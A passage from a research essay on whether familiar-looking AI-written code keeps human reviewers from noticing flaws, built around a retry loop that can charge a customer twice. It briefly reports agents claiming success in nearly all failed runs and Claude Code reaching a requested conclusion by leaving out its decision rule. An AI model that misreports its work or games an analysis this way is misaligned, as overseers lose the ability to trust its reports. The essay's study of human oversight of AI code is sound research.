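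From earlier results, Wiley and Jolly expected a novice working alone to solve four of the ten problems and a knowledgeable student to solve two. If a mixed pair, with one of each, had only pooled answers found independently, it would have failed a problem with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and so would have solved about five. The mixed pairs did much better. But pairs had two minutes per problem, while students working alone in Wiley's original experiments had thirty seconds, so the extra time could explain some of the gain.

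Comparing the kinds of pair avoids this problem, but there were only seven pairs of each kind. Wiley and Jolly call the advantage over novice pairs significant, although a two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.06. The advantage over knowledgeable pairs is even less certain.

If the advantage is real, it didn't come from the novices alone, because each partner contributed about half of the correct answers. Pairs that included a knowledgeable student also said more of the wrong baseball answers aloud, and Wiley and Jolly suggest that hearing a wrong answer helps people move on from it. That can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of knowledgeable students also said such answers and still solved fewer problems. Saying the familiar solution aloud would also be less useful with working code, because it doesn't expose anything wrong with the solution.

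Some evidence suggests that considering several explanations for a bug helps programmers. In Alaboudi and LaToza's debugging experiment, the researchers gave people two possible explanations, one of them correct, and this helped. A reviewer who has to think of the explanations, however, may list several versions of the same wrong idea.

Reviewers might be less influenced by an idea in someone else's code if they sketched their own solution before reading it. None of these experiments tested this, but the untrained control groups in the water-jar experiments mostly found the short method because they hadn't yet learned the long one, and a reviewer who sketches first similarly hasn't yet seen the other person's idea. Sketching would help less against an idea the reviewer already knows well, because the reviewer would probably sketch that one first.

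## How an agent's conventional code could fixate a reviewer

A chess player has to think of the familiar win, but a reviewer of AI-written code finds the familiar solution already on the screen. The argument that it could fixate the reviewer has five premises:

1. Coding agents tend to produce familiar solutions.
2. Familiar code activates the reviewer's schema for that kind of code.
3. The reviewer's attention goes to what the schema covers.
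4. The flaw, or the better option, lies outside the schema.
5. Nothing signals a problem, so the reviewer has no reason to look further.

The argument depends on all five, and the evidence is uneven. Several studies from 2026 examine how conventional AI-written code is. The claims about schemas and attention rest mostly on the older experiments with chess players and programmers. Whether a flaw is hidden and silent depends on the code.

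### How conventional AI-written code is

Jangra and Muresan's *DivAlgo* (2026) compared human solutions to 1,000 programming-contest problems with 50 solutions per problem from each of 24 AI models. Its score estimates how many different algorithms a set of solutions contains. Human solutions scored 14.3 on average, while the most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.8. The models also tended to use whichever human approach was more popular.

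Different models seem to share many habits, because pooling the solutions of all 24 models produced less variety than giving one model a better prompt. Comparing one model with many people may therefore not be the only reason the models' solutions look repetitive, although one programmer who solved the same problem fifty times would also repeat themselves.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 functions from open-source projects with versions that AI models wrote from the same descriptions. The AI versions were about half as long. They were also more predictable when the researchers replaced all names with placeholders to compare only structure. In Python, each word or symbol of human code carried about 0.95 bits of information given the ones before it, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for AI code.

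But predictable code isn't necessarily familiar to a human reader. Those figures come from statistical models trained on each author's own code. In C, a statistical model trained on human code predicted other human code better than it predicted any AI model's code, so AI-written code may be repetitive in its own style. That comparison included names, which account for much of the difference between authors. Most of the code came from old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

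Agents sometimes vary their approach. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each run a full analysis twenty times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Codex's methods were about as varied as those of human research teams, and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. But trying many variants is normal in such an analysis, while an agent asked for a payment function usually writes only one version.

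Models that reason before they answer may also write less conventional code. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), most of seven models converged on similar programs when they rewrote code repeatedly, but the versions with reasoning wrote more varied programs than the same models without it.

Training is one likely reason that agents give conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people who rate AI responses prefer typical ones even when the alternatives are equally correct, so a model trained on their ratings learns to give typical responses. It adds that some models' responses are more varied than the data they should match. The first premise, that agents write conventional code, is therefore plausible for routine code but doubtful as a general rule.

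### Whether the models get stuck themselves

An agent may write conventional code because it is stuck on one idea or because that code is the most likely answer. The reviewer sees the same code either way, but the cause matters when the reviewer asks for an alternative or relies on the agent to check its own work.

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of the Einstellung effect to language models. It used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which players sort sixteen clues into four groups. In one puzzle, the clues Churchill, Marx and Castro can mislead solvers into looking for a group of historical figures. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models of 2023 were far weaker than current ones.

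Later tests used medical questions. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner, which often suggests bleeding in the brain, but has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best of the models tested, all from January 2025 or earlier, scored 52%. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) later reported an average of about 37% on these questions, but its average includes many small models, so it is a poor guide to the best ones.

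A low score alone doesn't show whether the cause was fixation, ignorance or carelessness. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs of cases that differ almost only in the evidence that decides between two diseases. When GPT-5 diagnosed the first case correctly, it gave the same diagnosis, now wrong, for the second case 52% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 61% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 43% of the time. This tests whether a model misses flaws, because the familiar diagnosis no longer fits. But the models didn't have to show that they could recognize the other disease in an ordinary case, so some of the errors may still be due to ignorance.

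Experiments with agents are closer to software work. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents do a task with a software tool, then changed the tool without telling them. In one case, a calendar's `attendees` field was renamed `guests`. The calendar still accepted the old name without an error, but saved the event with no participants. For changes of this kind, experienced agents succeeded only 49% of the time even when the tool's description listed the new name, while agents without the earlier experience nearly always succeeded.

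The agents in that experiment had no indication that the old call had failed, but even a visible failure doesn't always help. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed, and that telling them not to makes no difference. Replacing the exact call in their record with a description of the failure stopped the exact repeats.

Models differ widely, however. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents several sets of tools for the same job and changed, without warning, which set was reliable. Three models stuck to a single routine in 50% to 66% of the periods after a possible change, but GPT-5.5 did so in 9%. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) detected no confirmation bias in Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, but a large effect in two versions of GPT-5.6. A reviewer therefore can't assume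 that an agent has considered the alternatives, or that it is unable to.

### A payment that goes through twice

The evidence that familiar code directs a reader's attention comes from studies of people. Détienne's experts failed to check values they strongly expected, and the blocked Candidate Masters kept looking at the squares of the smothered mate. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) claims more broadly that experts' mental models steer their attention only to familiar solutions, but it cites Wiley's word puzzles about baseball, which did not test experts in their own field.

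The rest of the argument is easier to judge with a particular piece of code. Suppose an agent writes this function for an online shop:

```python
def charge_order(api, order):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return api.charge(order.customer, order.total)
        except TimeoutError:
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
    raise PaymentFailed(order.id)
```

This is a standard retry loop. If the payment company doesn't reply in time, the function waits and tries again, and it stops after three attempts. A programmer's schema for such a loop probably covers the number of attempts, the length of the waits, and what happens when every attempt fails.

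Repeating the charge after a timeout can bill the customer twice. A timeout means only that no reply arrived, and the payment company may have charged the customer before the connection dropped. If this happened to one order in 10,000, a shop with a million orders a year would charge about a hundred customers twice.

The usual remedy is to send an identifier, called an idempotency key, with every attempt:

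```python
return api.charge(order.customer, order.total, key=order.id)
```

If the payment company supports such keys, it recognizes the second request as a repeat and returns the first result without charging again. Because the flaw in the original function is a missing key, no line in it looks wrong. Omissions may be common in AI-written code. Improta and colleagues think the AI functions in their study were shorter partly because they left out error handling and unusual cases, but they measured length, not omissions.

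The original function also has a smaller flaw that is easier to see. After the third failure, it waits four seconds for no reason before giving up. A reviewer who notices this may feel that they have done their job, as a radiologist may after finding one abnormality.

The chess experiments have different implications for different versions of the code. Suppose first that the loop sends the key and works correctly, but the payment company's own library could handle the retries with a single setting. The reviewer can then miss only an improvement, like the Candidate Masters who saw a smothered mate and missed the shorter one. Missing it is an Einstellung effect only if the reviewer knows about the setting and would have thought of it without reading the loop. A reviewer might also reasonably stop looking, since the setting would save only a few lines of code.

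Now suppose the idempotency key is missing and a test fails. The test uses a fake payment company that charges the customer but loses its first reply, so the function tries again and the test finds two charges instead of one. This is closest to the chess position in which the familiar win no longer worked, and every expert who had missed the better move then found it. But those experts already knew the better pattern. A reviewer who has never heard of idempotency keys might just make the function wait longer for a reply. That would make double charges rarer without preventing them, and the test would still fail.

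In the most worrying version, the key is missing but the fake payment company always times out before charging anyone, so all the tests pass. The agent's summary may not help, because Xu and colleagues found that agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs when the tool's documentation was complete.

The chess evidence on such silent flaws is limited and mixed. A few strong players seem to have overlooked a flaw in a familiar idea, but the experts in Sheridan and Reingold's study avoided all the blunders, which they could foresee by thinking ahead. Anyone who asks what happens when a reply gets lost can likewise foresee the double charge in seconds.

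But chess players always have an opponent, so they habitually look for the reply that would hurt them most. A reviewer has to remember to treat the network as an opponent. The chess results therefore give some reason to expect that reviewers will catch the flaw if they ask the right question, but little reason to expect that seeing a familiar loop will prompt them to ask it.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

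Conventional code may be correct more often, in which case trusting it is sensible. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray and colleagues (2015) found that code that was less predictable from other code was more likely to need a bug fix, and that it tended to become more predictable when programmers fixed it.

It isn't clear that less predictable code has more defects when an AI writes it. Improta and colleagues tested this at the level of functions, controlling for length. For human code, the correlation was tiny, about 0.06 in all three languages, though in the same direction that Ray and colleagues found. It was similarly weak for OpenAI's models. For two other models, the correlation was negative in Python (−0.18 for DeepSeek-Coder and −0.14 for Qwen2.5-Coder), meaning that their more predictable code had slightly more defects.

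These defects were warnings from automatic checking tools, and many concerned unused arguments or needless boilerplate. Such tools would probably not flag a double charge. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites a more relevant study, in which generated code was correct less often when the model had been less certain of it. But a model's certainty about its own code is different from a reviewer's familiarity with that code.

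Even if conventional code is more reliable, its remaining flaws could be harder to catch. Suppose 1,000 conventional changes contain 20 flaws and reviewers catch half of them, while 1,000 unusual changes contain 50 flaws and reviewers catch 90%. Ten flaws get through in the conventional code and only five in the unusual code. These numbers are invented, and if the two catch rates were close enough, fewer flaws would get through in the conventional code. So knowing which kind of code has fewer flaws after review requires evidence about how often reviewers catch them, as well as how often they occur.

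Convention can also help reviewers notice flaws. A loop that starts counting at an unexpected value stands out because readers know the usual one. If every other payment call in the shop's code sends a key, a call without one may stand out too. This objection is strong for flaws that depart from a convention, but it doesn't apply when the conventional code is itself unsuitable. The retry loop is suitable for fetching a weather report but not for making a payment, and it looks the same in both places.

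The most serious objection is that reviewing a solution differs from producing one. The chess players had to find a move, while a reviewer has to judge existing code, and may look for faults more readily in code that somebody else wrote. The reviewer might also have thought of a different solution first, so that the agent's code competes with that idea instead of reinforcing it. A reviewer who doesn't mention a better design may have seen it and decided it wasn't worth the rework.

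People can also fixate on a solution that someone else supplies. Design students who were shown an example of a coffee mug, for instance, copied its mouthpiece. But those students, like the chess players, were working out their own solutions, whereas a reviewer evaluates code that an agent has already written. The chess results therefore give reason to suspect that conventional code could fixate a reviewer, but only experiments with reviewers can show whether it does.

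### Plans instead of code

Many agents write a plan before they change any code. For the shop, the plan might be to add a retry loop around the payment call, log any failures and test the timeouts. This sounds sensible but doesn't mention idempotency keys. No test can fail at this stage, so the reviewer gets no warning of the double charge. However, an alternative is easier to adopt before anyone has written the code, so a reviewer has more reason to look for one.

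The chess experiment on strategic plans is only loosely relevant, because most of the specialists in it rejected a familiar plan that had become good again, whereas a fixated reviewer would accept a familiar one that is unsuitable.

A reviewer who approves a plan also can't be sure that the agent will follow it. In an experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 statistical models on average, but it ran about 53. Codex ran about as many as planned on average, but individual runs ranged from 2 to 58 models.

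In their experiment, when they told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. It did this by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. A reviewer who checked only that the statistical methods looked standard could easily have missed this omission.

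## Studies of people checking AI-written code and plans

If familiar-looking solutions fixate reviewers, reviewers should miss more errors in conventional code than in unusual code that is equally hard to understand. None of the studies described here compared the two. Several experiments instead varied what the researchers told people about the code's origin, which tests how trust in AI affects their judgement. Trust is separate from fixation, because a familiar solution could fixate a reviewer whether a person or a machine wrote it.

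### Labelling code as AI-written

For *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues recorded the gaze of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that each passage was labelled for some reviewers and not for others.

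Reviewers looked longer at the labelled passages, though the label made little difference for short, simple ones. It added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex passage of 25 lines.

The distance that reviewers' eyes jumped between pauses stayed the same. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of thorough reading and conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without checking it more thoroughly. This conclusion seems too strong, because someone who reads a passage twice makes jumps of the same length both times. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 reviewers used it, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the prompt with the code.

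The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't score whether reviewers found them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra time helped.

The interviews are more useful for separating trust from fixation. Twelve reviewers said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected few logic errors and focused on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on logic. A reviewer who trusts AI could miss a double charge because they don't expect AI to make that kind of mistake, even if they have never seen a retry loop before.

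One game developer said that strange code from a person probably has a reason behind it, whereas strange code from an AI stands out at once. If many reviewers think this way, labeling code as AI-written would make them more suspicious of unusual code than of conventional code. Nobody has tested whether the label has this effect.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers rated the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether a note said that the author had used AI, and whether the author was described as a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI note had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, but the senior title raised both.

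The effect of the title clearly shows engineers judging code by its source. Familiarity can't explain it, since the same code was equally familiar under either title. It is less clear why the note about AI had no effect. Nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves, so the note may have meant little to them, and some may not have noticed it. Only 28 of 238 written comments on code with the note mentioned AI.

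Three of the four pieces of code had planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues analysed ratings and the number of comments, not the number of bugs found. Neither the note nor the title changed how many comments reviewers left. A reviewer can leave three comments about variable names and miss the bug, so comment counts are weak evidence about detection.

Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before they are added to a project. About 65% initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. When still unsure about a change, 44% said they would block it if an AI had written it, compared with 19% if a person had.

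People's reports of how carefully they check are a poor guide to what they catch, and the few experiments that measured performance had conflicting results. In a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, 28 developers searched and checked more, and repaired the code better, when they knew that AI had written it, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). But Rahman and colleagues describe a more recent experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers had to accept or reject a proposed change. Telling them that an AI had written it had no reliable effect. The tasks may explain the difference, since developers must work out what is wrong with code to repair it but can stop much earlier if they only have to accept or reject it.

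### Changing the code instead of the label

Singh and colleagues also varied the code's complexity, and developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Complexity can distort a test of familiarity, because unusual code is often harder to follow. Suppose 10% of reviewers miss a flaw because the code looks familiar, and 20% miss the same flaw in an unusual version because the code confuses them. The conventional code would appear safer even though its familiarity caused some reviewers to miss the flaw. An experimenter has to make the two versions equally difficult before comparing them.

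Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions to a JavaScript problem, either with or without explanatory comments, then measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled the AI's. The comments affected how much of the AI's code people adopted, though they didn't change what the code did. That could be sensible, since comments make code easier to understand. The measure also doesn't distinguish people who adopted a good solution from people who adopted a bad one.

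For *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. AI models had written all the fixes, and each one passed the project's tests. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two fixes and let them choose again. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few said its origin was the reason, but most ignored the claim.

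When they first chose, people preferred fixes that seemed correct, made clear how they removed the security flaw, kept the program's other functions working, and looked easy to install. These preferences don't show fixation, because people saw both options on the screen and didn't have to think of an alternative. By contrast, a reviewer of an agent's code usually sees only one version.

### Starting from an AI-written review

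Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether an AI's comments narrow reviewers' search for problems. They planted 48 issues in twelve short Java and Python programs, ranging from inaccurate documentation to logic errors, such as a hexadecimal converter that used base 8 instead of 16. 29 developers carried out 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. They worked without help, started from a review by ChatGPT, or started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers told them that an AI had written this last review.

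| Starting point | Issues in the final review (average) | Different lines that reviewers commented on |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 7.7 | 484 |
| ChatGPT's review | 11.8 | 371 |
| Review listing every planted issue | 9.6 | 407 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues, but as a group they commented on 23% fewer lines than those who worked alone. They kept an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 issues ChatGPT listed. Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers focus on the places the AI points out.

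Some of this narrowing is automatic, because developers who start from the same list and keep most of it will comment on many of the same lines even if they search the whole program. Individual reviews also covered about as many lines in each condition. The evidence therefore shows more clearly that the reviews became more alike than that each reviewer looked at less code. Eye tracking could have settled whether they looked at less.

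The planted issues are a better test. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of them on average. Developers who started from those reviews ended up with a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no help. If ChatGPT's reviews had contained a random 42% of the issues, and the developers had found half of the rest, they would have ended up with about 71%.

We would expect that shortfall if the list had narrowed the developers' search. But ChatGPT may have found mostly the issues that are easy for everyone to find, in which case the developers would have added little to its list even after a normal search. The comparison between the two conditions is also imprecise. According to the statistical model, the odds of finding a planted issue with ChatGPT's review could plausibly have been anywhere from half to twice the odds without it.

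If the list did narrow the search, the developers may have trusted ChatGPT to have found the important problems, or felt that the job was done once the list was long enough. They weren't obviously rushing, since they took about as long with a ready-made review as without one. Lack of knowledge is a less likely cause, because the groups reviewed the same programs and the unaided developers found half of the issues.

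None of these causes requires the code to look familiar. The developers may have been stuck on a list of complaints about the code, whereas the reviewer in the argument about agents is stuck on the solution itself. The result is still relevant to teams that have one AI check another's code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments, which would keep it from influencing the reviewer's first search for problems.

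In the earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, seeing another reviewer's comment about one bug did not detectably make reviewers more likely to miss bugs of other types. Reviewers can tell that one comment is not a full review and that there is more to check, but they may take a list of nine issues to be complete.

### Fixation during AI-assisted programming

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary work in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They watched seven students and seven professional developers program with AI tools for an hour each, and divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, of which 808 involved AI. For each action, they recorded any signs of bias and whether the developer later undid or discarded it, much as Chattopadhyay and colleagues had done before such tools were common. Four of their bias categories roughly separate fixation, familiarity,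 over-trust and haste.

| Category | What it means | Actions involving AI | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Keeping to a first assumption despite new evidence | 76 | 43% |
| Familiarity preference | Choosing a known approach even if it is worse | 89 | 28% |
| Suggester preference | Accepting advice because a machine gave it | 102 | 22% |
| Instant gratification | Taking a quick result despite later costs | 156 | 29% |

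Haste and over-trust were both more common than fixation. Zhou and colleagues describe a developer who did not want to deal with HTML and pasted in a complete solution from ChatGPT without reading it, so he can't have been fixated on its design. When it failed, he did the same with another tool until something ran.

Developers reversed 43% of the fixated actions, compared with 29% of all actions involving AI. One woman pasted ChatGPT's code for reading a file and got an error. She blamed the programming environment and kept copying the same code into new cells until she noticed that the file's location was wrong. She was clearly fixated, but on a wrong explanation for an error she could see.

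Zhou and colleagues also report a significant link between familiarity preference and reversals. But developers reversed 28% of the actions that showed this preference, slightly less than the average, so the link can't mean that familiar choices went wrong more often than other uses of AI.

In a session closer to the Einstellung effect, a developer accepted GitHub Copilot's suggestion for reorganizing a function and called it correct. After an error, she remembered the right approach and wrote the function herself, saying that the suggestion "kinda threw me off". She evidently knew the right approach but didn't think of it for a while. It is unclear whether she would have thought of it sooner without the suggestion. The error made her reconsider, and a flaw that produced no error would not have prompted her to do so.

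The developers in this study reversed 25% of their actions, compared with 53% in the earlier study without AI. They may have made fewer mistakes or noticed fewer. The main weakness of counting reversals is that it cannot distinguish between the two.

### Checking a plan before the agent acts

A plan contains less detail than code, so a reviewer has less to check but also fewer clues that something is missing. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a study of 248 people who used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers examined how people's involvement in each stage affected their trust and the results.

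People who took part could correct the agent's plan when it was poor or a step when it went wrong, which could improve the outcome. But taking part didn't help them judge when to trust the outcome. He and colleagues suggest that the agent's plans misled people because they looked plausible even when they were wrong. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions.

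A wrong plan could look plausible because its steps are familiar, because it is well written, or because the user doesn't know what a good plan needs. Because He and colleagues didn't compare familiar plans with unfamiliar ones, their results can't separate these reasons. In some tasks, people who could change the plan made it worse. Fixation on the agent's plan can't explain this, because fixated people would have left the plan alone.

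The study also used everyday tasks. Most people know what booking a flight involves, but a plan for a payment system can leave out something whose absence only a specialist would notice. The study is therefore better evidence of misplaced trust in plans than of how well an experienced programmer would review one.

People can also have fixed ideas about the tool itself. Liu and colleagues studied functional fixedness in chat search by having 450 online workers use ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes on a question such as whether employers should use AI in hiring. People with a lot of search engine experience tended to write structured queries and change them little. Frequent users of voice assistants preferred short commands. People wrote more detailed and varied prompts when an answer disappointed them.

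Liu and colleagues infer fixedness from these correlations between past habits and present behaviour, but people may also keep writing short queries because those work well enough or because they are in a hurry. The study is about what people expect a chatbot to do, and involves no code. Its most relevant finding is that people changed their approach after a visible disappointment. A reviewer who gets a plausible plan from an agent has had no such disappointment, and may not think to ask for two other plans to compare it with.

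### What gets through in real projects

Experiments last about an hour, but some reviewers check agents' work every day. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests from AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Over the same period, the approval rate for human pull requests in the same projects fell, and the agents' pull requests did not change in size.

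The paper's explanation is that busy reviewers got used to approving agents' work. Fixation could produce the same pattern, since an agent's style becomes more familiar with every review. Learning could too, if reviewers found out which tasks an agent does well and gave it more of those. The approval rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show whether the extra approvals let in more flaws.

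Bugs that appear after a change has been accepted come closer to showing what reviewers missed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the accepted pull requests that introduced them. The share of pull requests that introduced a bug was slightly smaller for agents than for humans, but the difference was statistically reliable in only one of the periods compared.

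This is some reassurance about the quality of the code that projects accept, but it doesn't measure how well people review. Few bugs may get through because reviewers catch many, or because the code contained few to begin with. Many agents' pull requests also get no human review at all, according to research that Rahman and colleagues cite, so nobody reviewed the code containing some of these bugs. The count also leaves out silent flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

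Later corrections have a similar limitation. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that developers changed agents' code less often than human code after accepting it. The changes to agents' code were more often corrections than adaptations to new needs, which was not the case for human code. This might mean reviewers had missed errors, but agents may also do work that rarely needs adapting.

Another approach is to run an automatic checker on accepted changes, as *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) did for agents' bug-fixing pull requests. A checker can find problems that remain, but it can't show whether the reviewer overlooked them or decided they didn't matter. None of these records measure how conventional the code looked.

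### Does experience help?

Few of these studies allow a fair comparison between experienced and inexperienced reviewers. Tufano and colleagues included years of programming in their statistical model and found no detectable effect. They estimated that ten more years of programming multiplied the odds of finding a planted issue by about 0.84, but anything from 0.55 to 1.3 is plausible, so experience could have helped a little or hurt quite a lot. They didn't test whether experienced developers relied less on ChatGPT's list.

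The other studies also found similar effects in more and less experienced people. Li and colleagues found that comments affected whether people adopted AI code, regardless of their expertise. In Zhou and colleagues' sessions, three of the seven students and four of the seven professionals showed fixation when using AI. At Microsoft, senior and junior reviewers favored senior authors about equally.

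Experience doesn't obviously protect people from these influences, but none of these researchers tested whether reviewers had the knowledge needed to find a flaw. Strong chess players had a large advantage on exactly the patterns they knew well. Years of programming are a crude substitute for a chess rating, because someone who has programmed games for twenty years may know nothing about payment systems.

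### The missing experiment

A direct test would put the same flaw into a conventional and an unconventional version of the same code. The payment function that can charge a customer twice is a suitable example. The usual version repeats the charge in a loop. An unusual version could call itself again after each timeout:

```python
def charge_order(api, order, left=3):
    if left == 0:
        raise PaymentFailed(order.id)
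    try:
        return api.charge(order.customer, order.total)
    except TimeoutError:
        time.sleep(2 ** (3 - left))
        return charge_order(api, order, left - 1)
```

Like the loop, this function makes three attempts, waits one, two and four seconds, and omits the key that prevents a second charge. If reviewers miss the omission because the loop looks familiar, they should notice it less often in the loop than in this function.

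The two versions have to be equally difficult, but many programmers find functions that call themselves harder to follow. The experimenters could first ask other programmers what correct versions of each function do, and keep only the pairs that people understand equally quickly and accurately. But familiarity makes code easier to understand, so matching the versions this closely might remove much of the difference under study.

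Experimenters could get around this by teaching half of the reviewers one new pattern and the other half a different one, then showing everyone code in both. Each piece of code would be familiar to one group and new to the other, so any difference in difficulty between the patterns would cancel out. But an hour's training may create a much weaker mental set than years of work. Using programmers from two fields with different conventions would be more realistic, if the experimenters could find groups of equal skill.

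Reviewers who miss the omission may not know that repeating a charge is dangerous. To check this, a separate group of similar skill should see only the line that makes the charge, with a note that the program may run it more than once. If most of them spot the danger, lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain why others miss it in the loop. Reviewers who missed it in the loop could then see the single line too, as the chess players saw the position without the familiar mate.

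Two further changes would distinguish fixation from over-trust and haste. The experimenters could tell half of the reviewers that a colleague wrote the code. If that changed how many flaws reviewers found overall but left the gap between the versions the same, trust alone could not explain the gap. The experimenters could also give some reviewers plenty of time and a reward for each flaw they found. If the gap then disappeared, reviewers had probably just stopped early when the code looked ordinary.

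Gaze recordings would help most when a flaw is visible, such as a wrong number. With an omission, such as a missing key, reviewers have nothing on the screen to look at, so having them think aloud would be more useful. This would separate reviewers who never mention a lost reply from those who consider it and wrongly decide that it is harmless.

Testing whether reviewers miss improvements requires a separate experiment. The loop would be correct, but the payment company's library could do the same job with one setting. One group would review the loop and look for a simpler solution that is just as reliable. Another group would describe how they would solve the problem before seeing any code. If both groups know about the setting equally well but the second suggests it more often, seeing the loop has kept people in the first group from thinking of it.

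The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 70% of reviewers find the flaw in the unusual version and 50% find it in the loop. If each person reviewed one piece of code, the experimenters would need about 93 reviewers per version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Tufano and colleagues had 24 reviews per condition, but Butler and colleagues recruited 447 engineers, so a sample of the right size is possible.

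The table shows which parts of this design the existing studies contain.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did they score flaws found? | Record of reviewers' attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | Starting review | Yes | Actions in the code editor |
| Khojah and colleagues | AI label | No | Gaze |
| Butler and colleagues | AI note, author's title | No | None |
| Iannone and colleagues | Claimed author of each fix | No | Written reasons |
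| Zhou and colleagues | Nothing | No | Spoken thoughts |

Singh and colleagues also came close to the missing experiment. They varied a property of the code itself and counted how often people accepted incorrect changes, but that property was complexity, which a test of fixation would have to hold constant. Khojah and colleagues planted faults, used identical code in both conditions and recorded gaze. They would need to make two changes for a first test of fixation: score whether participants found the faults, and replace the labelled and unlabelled passages with conventional and unconventional ones.
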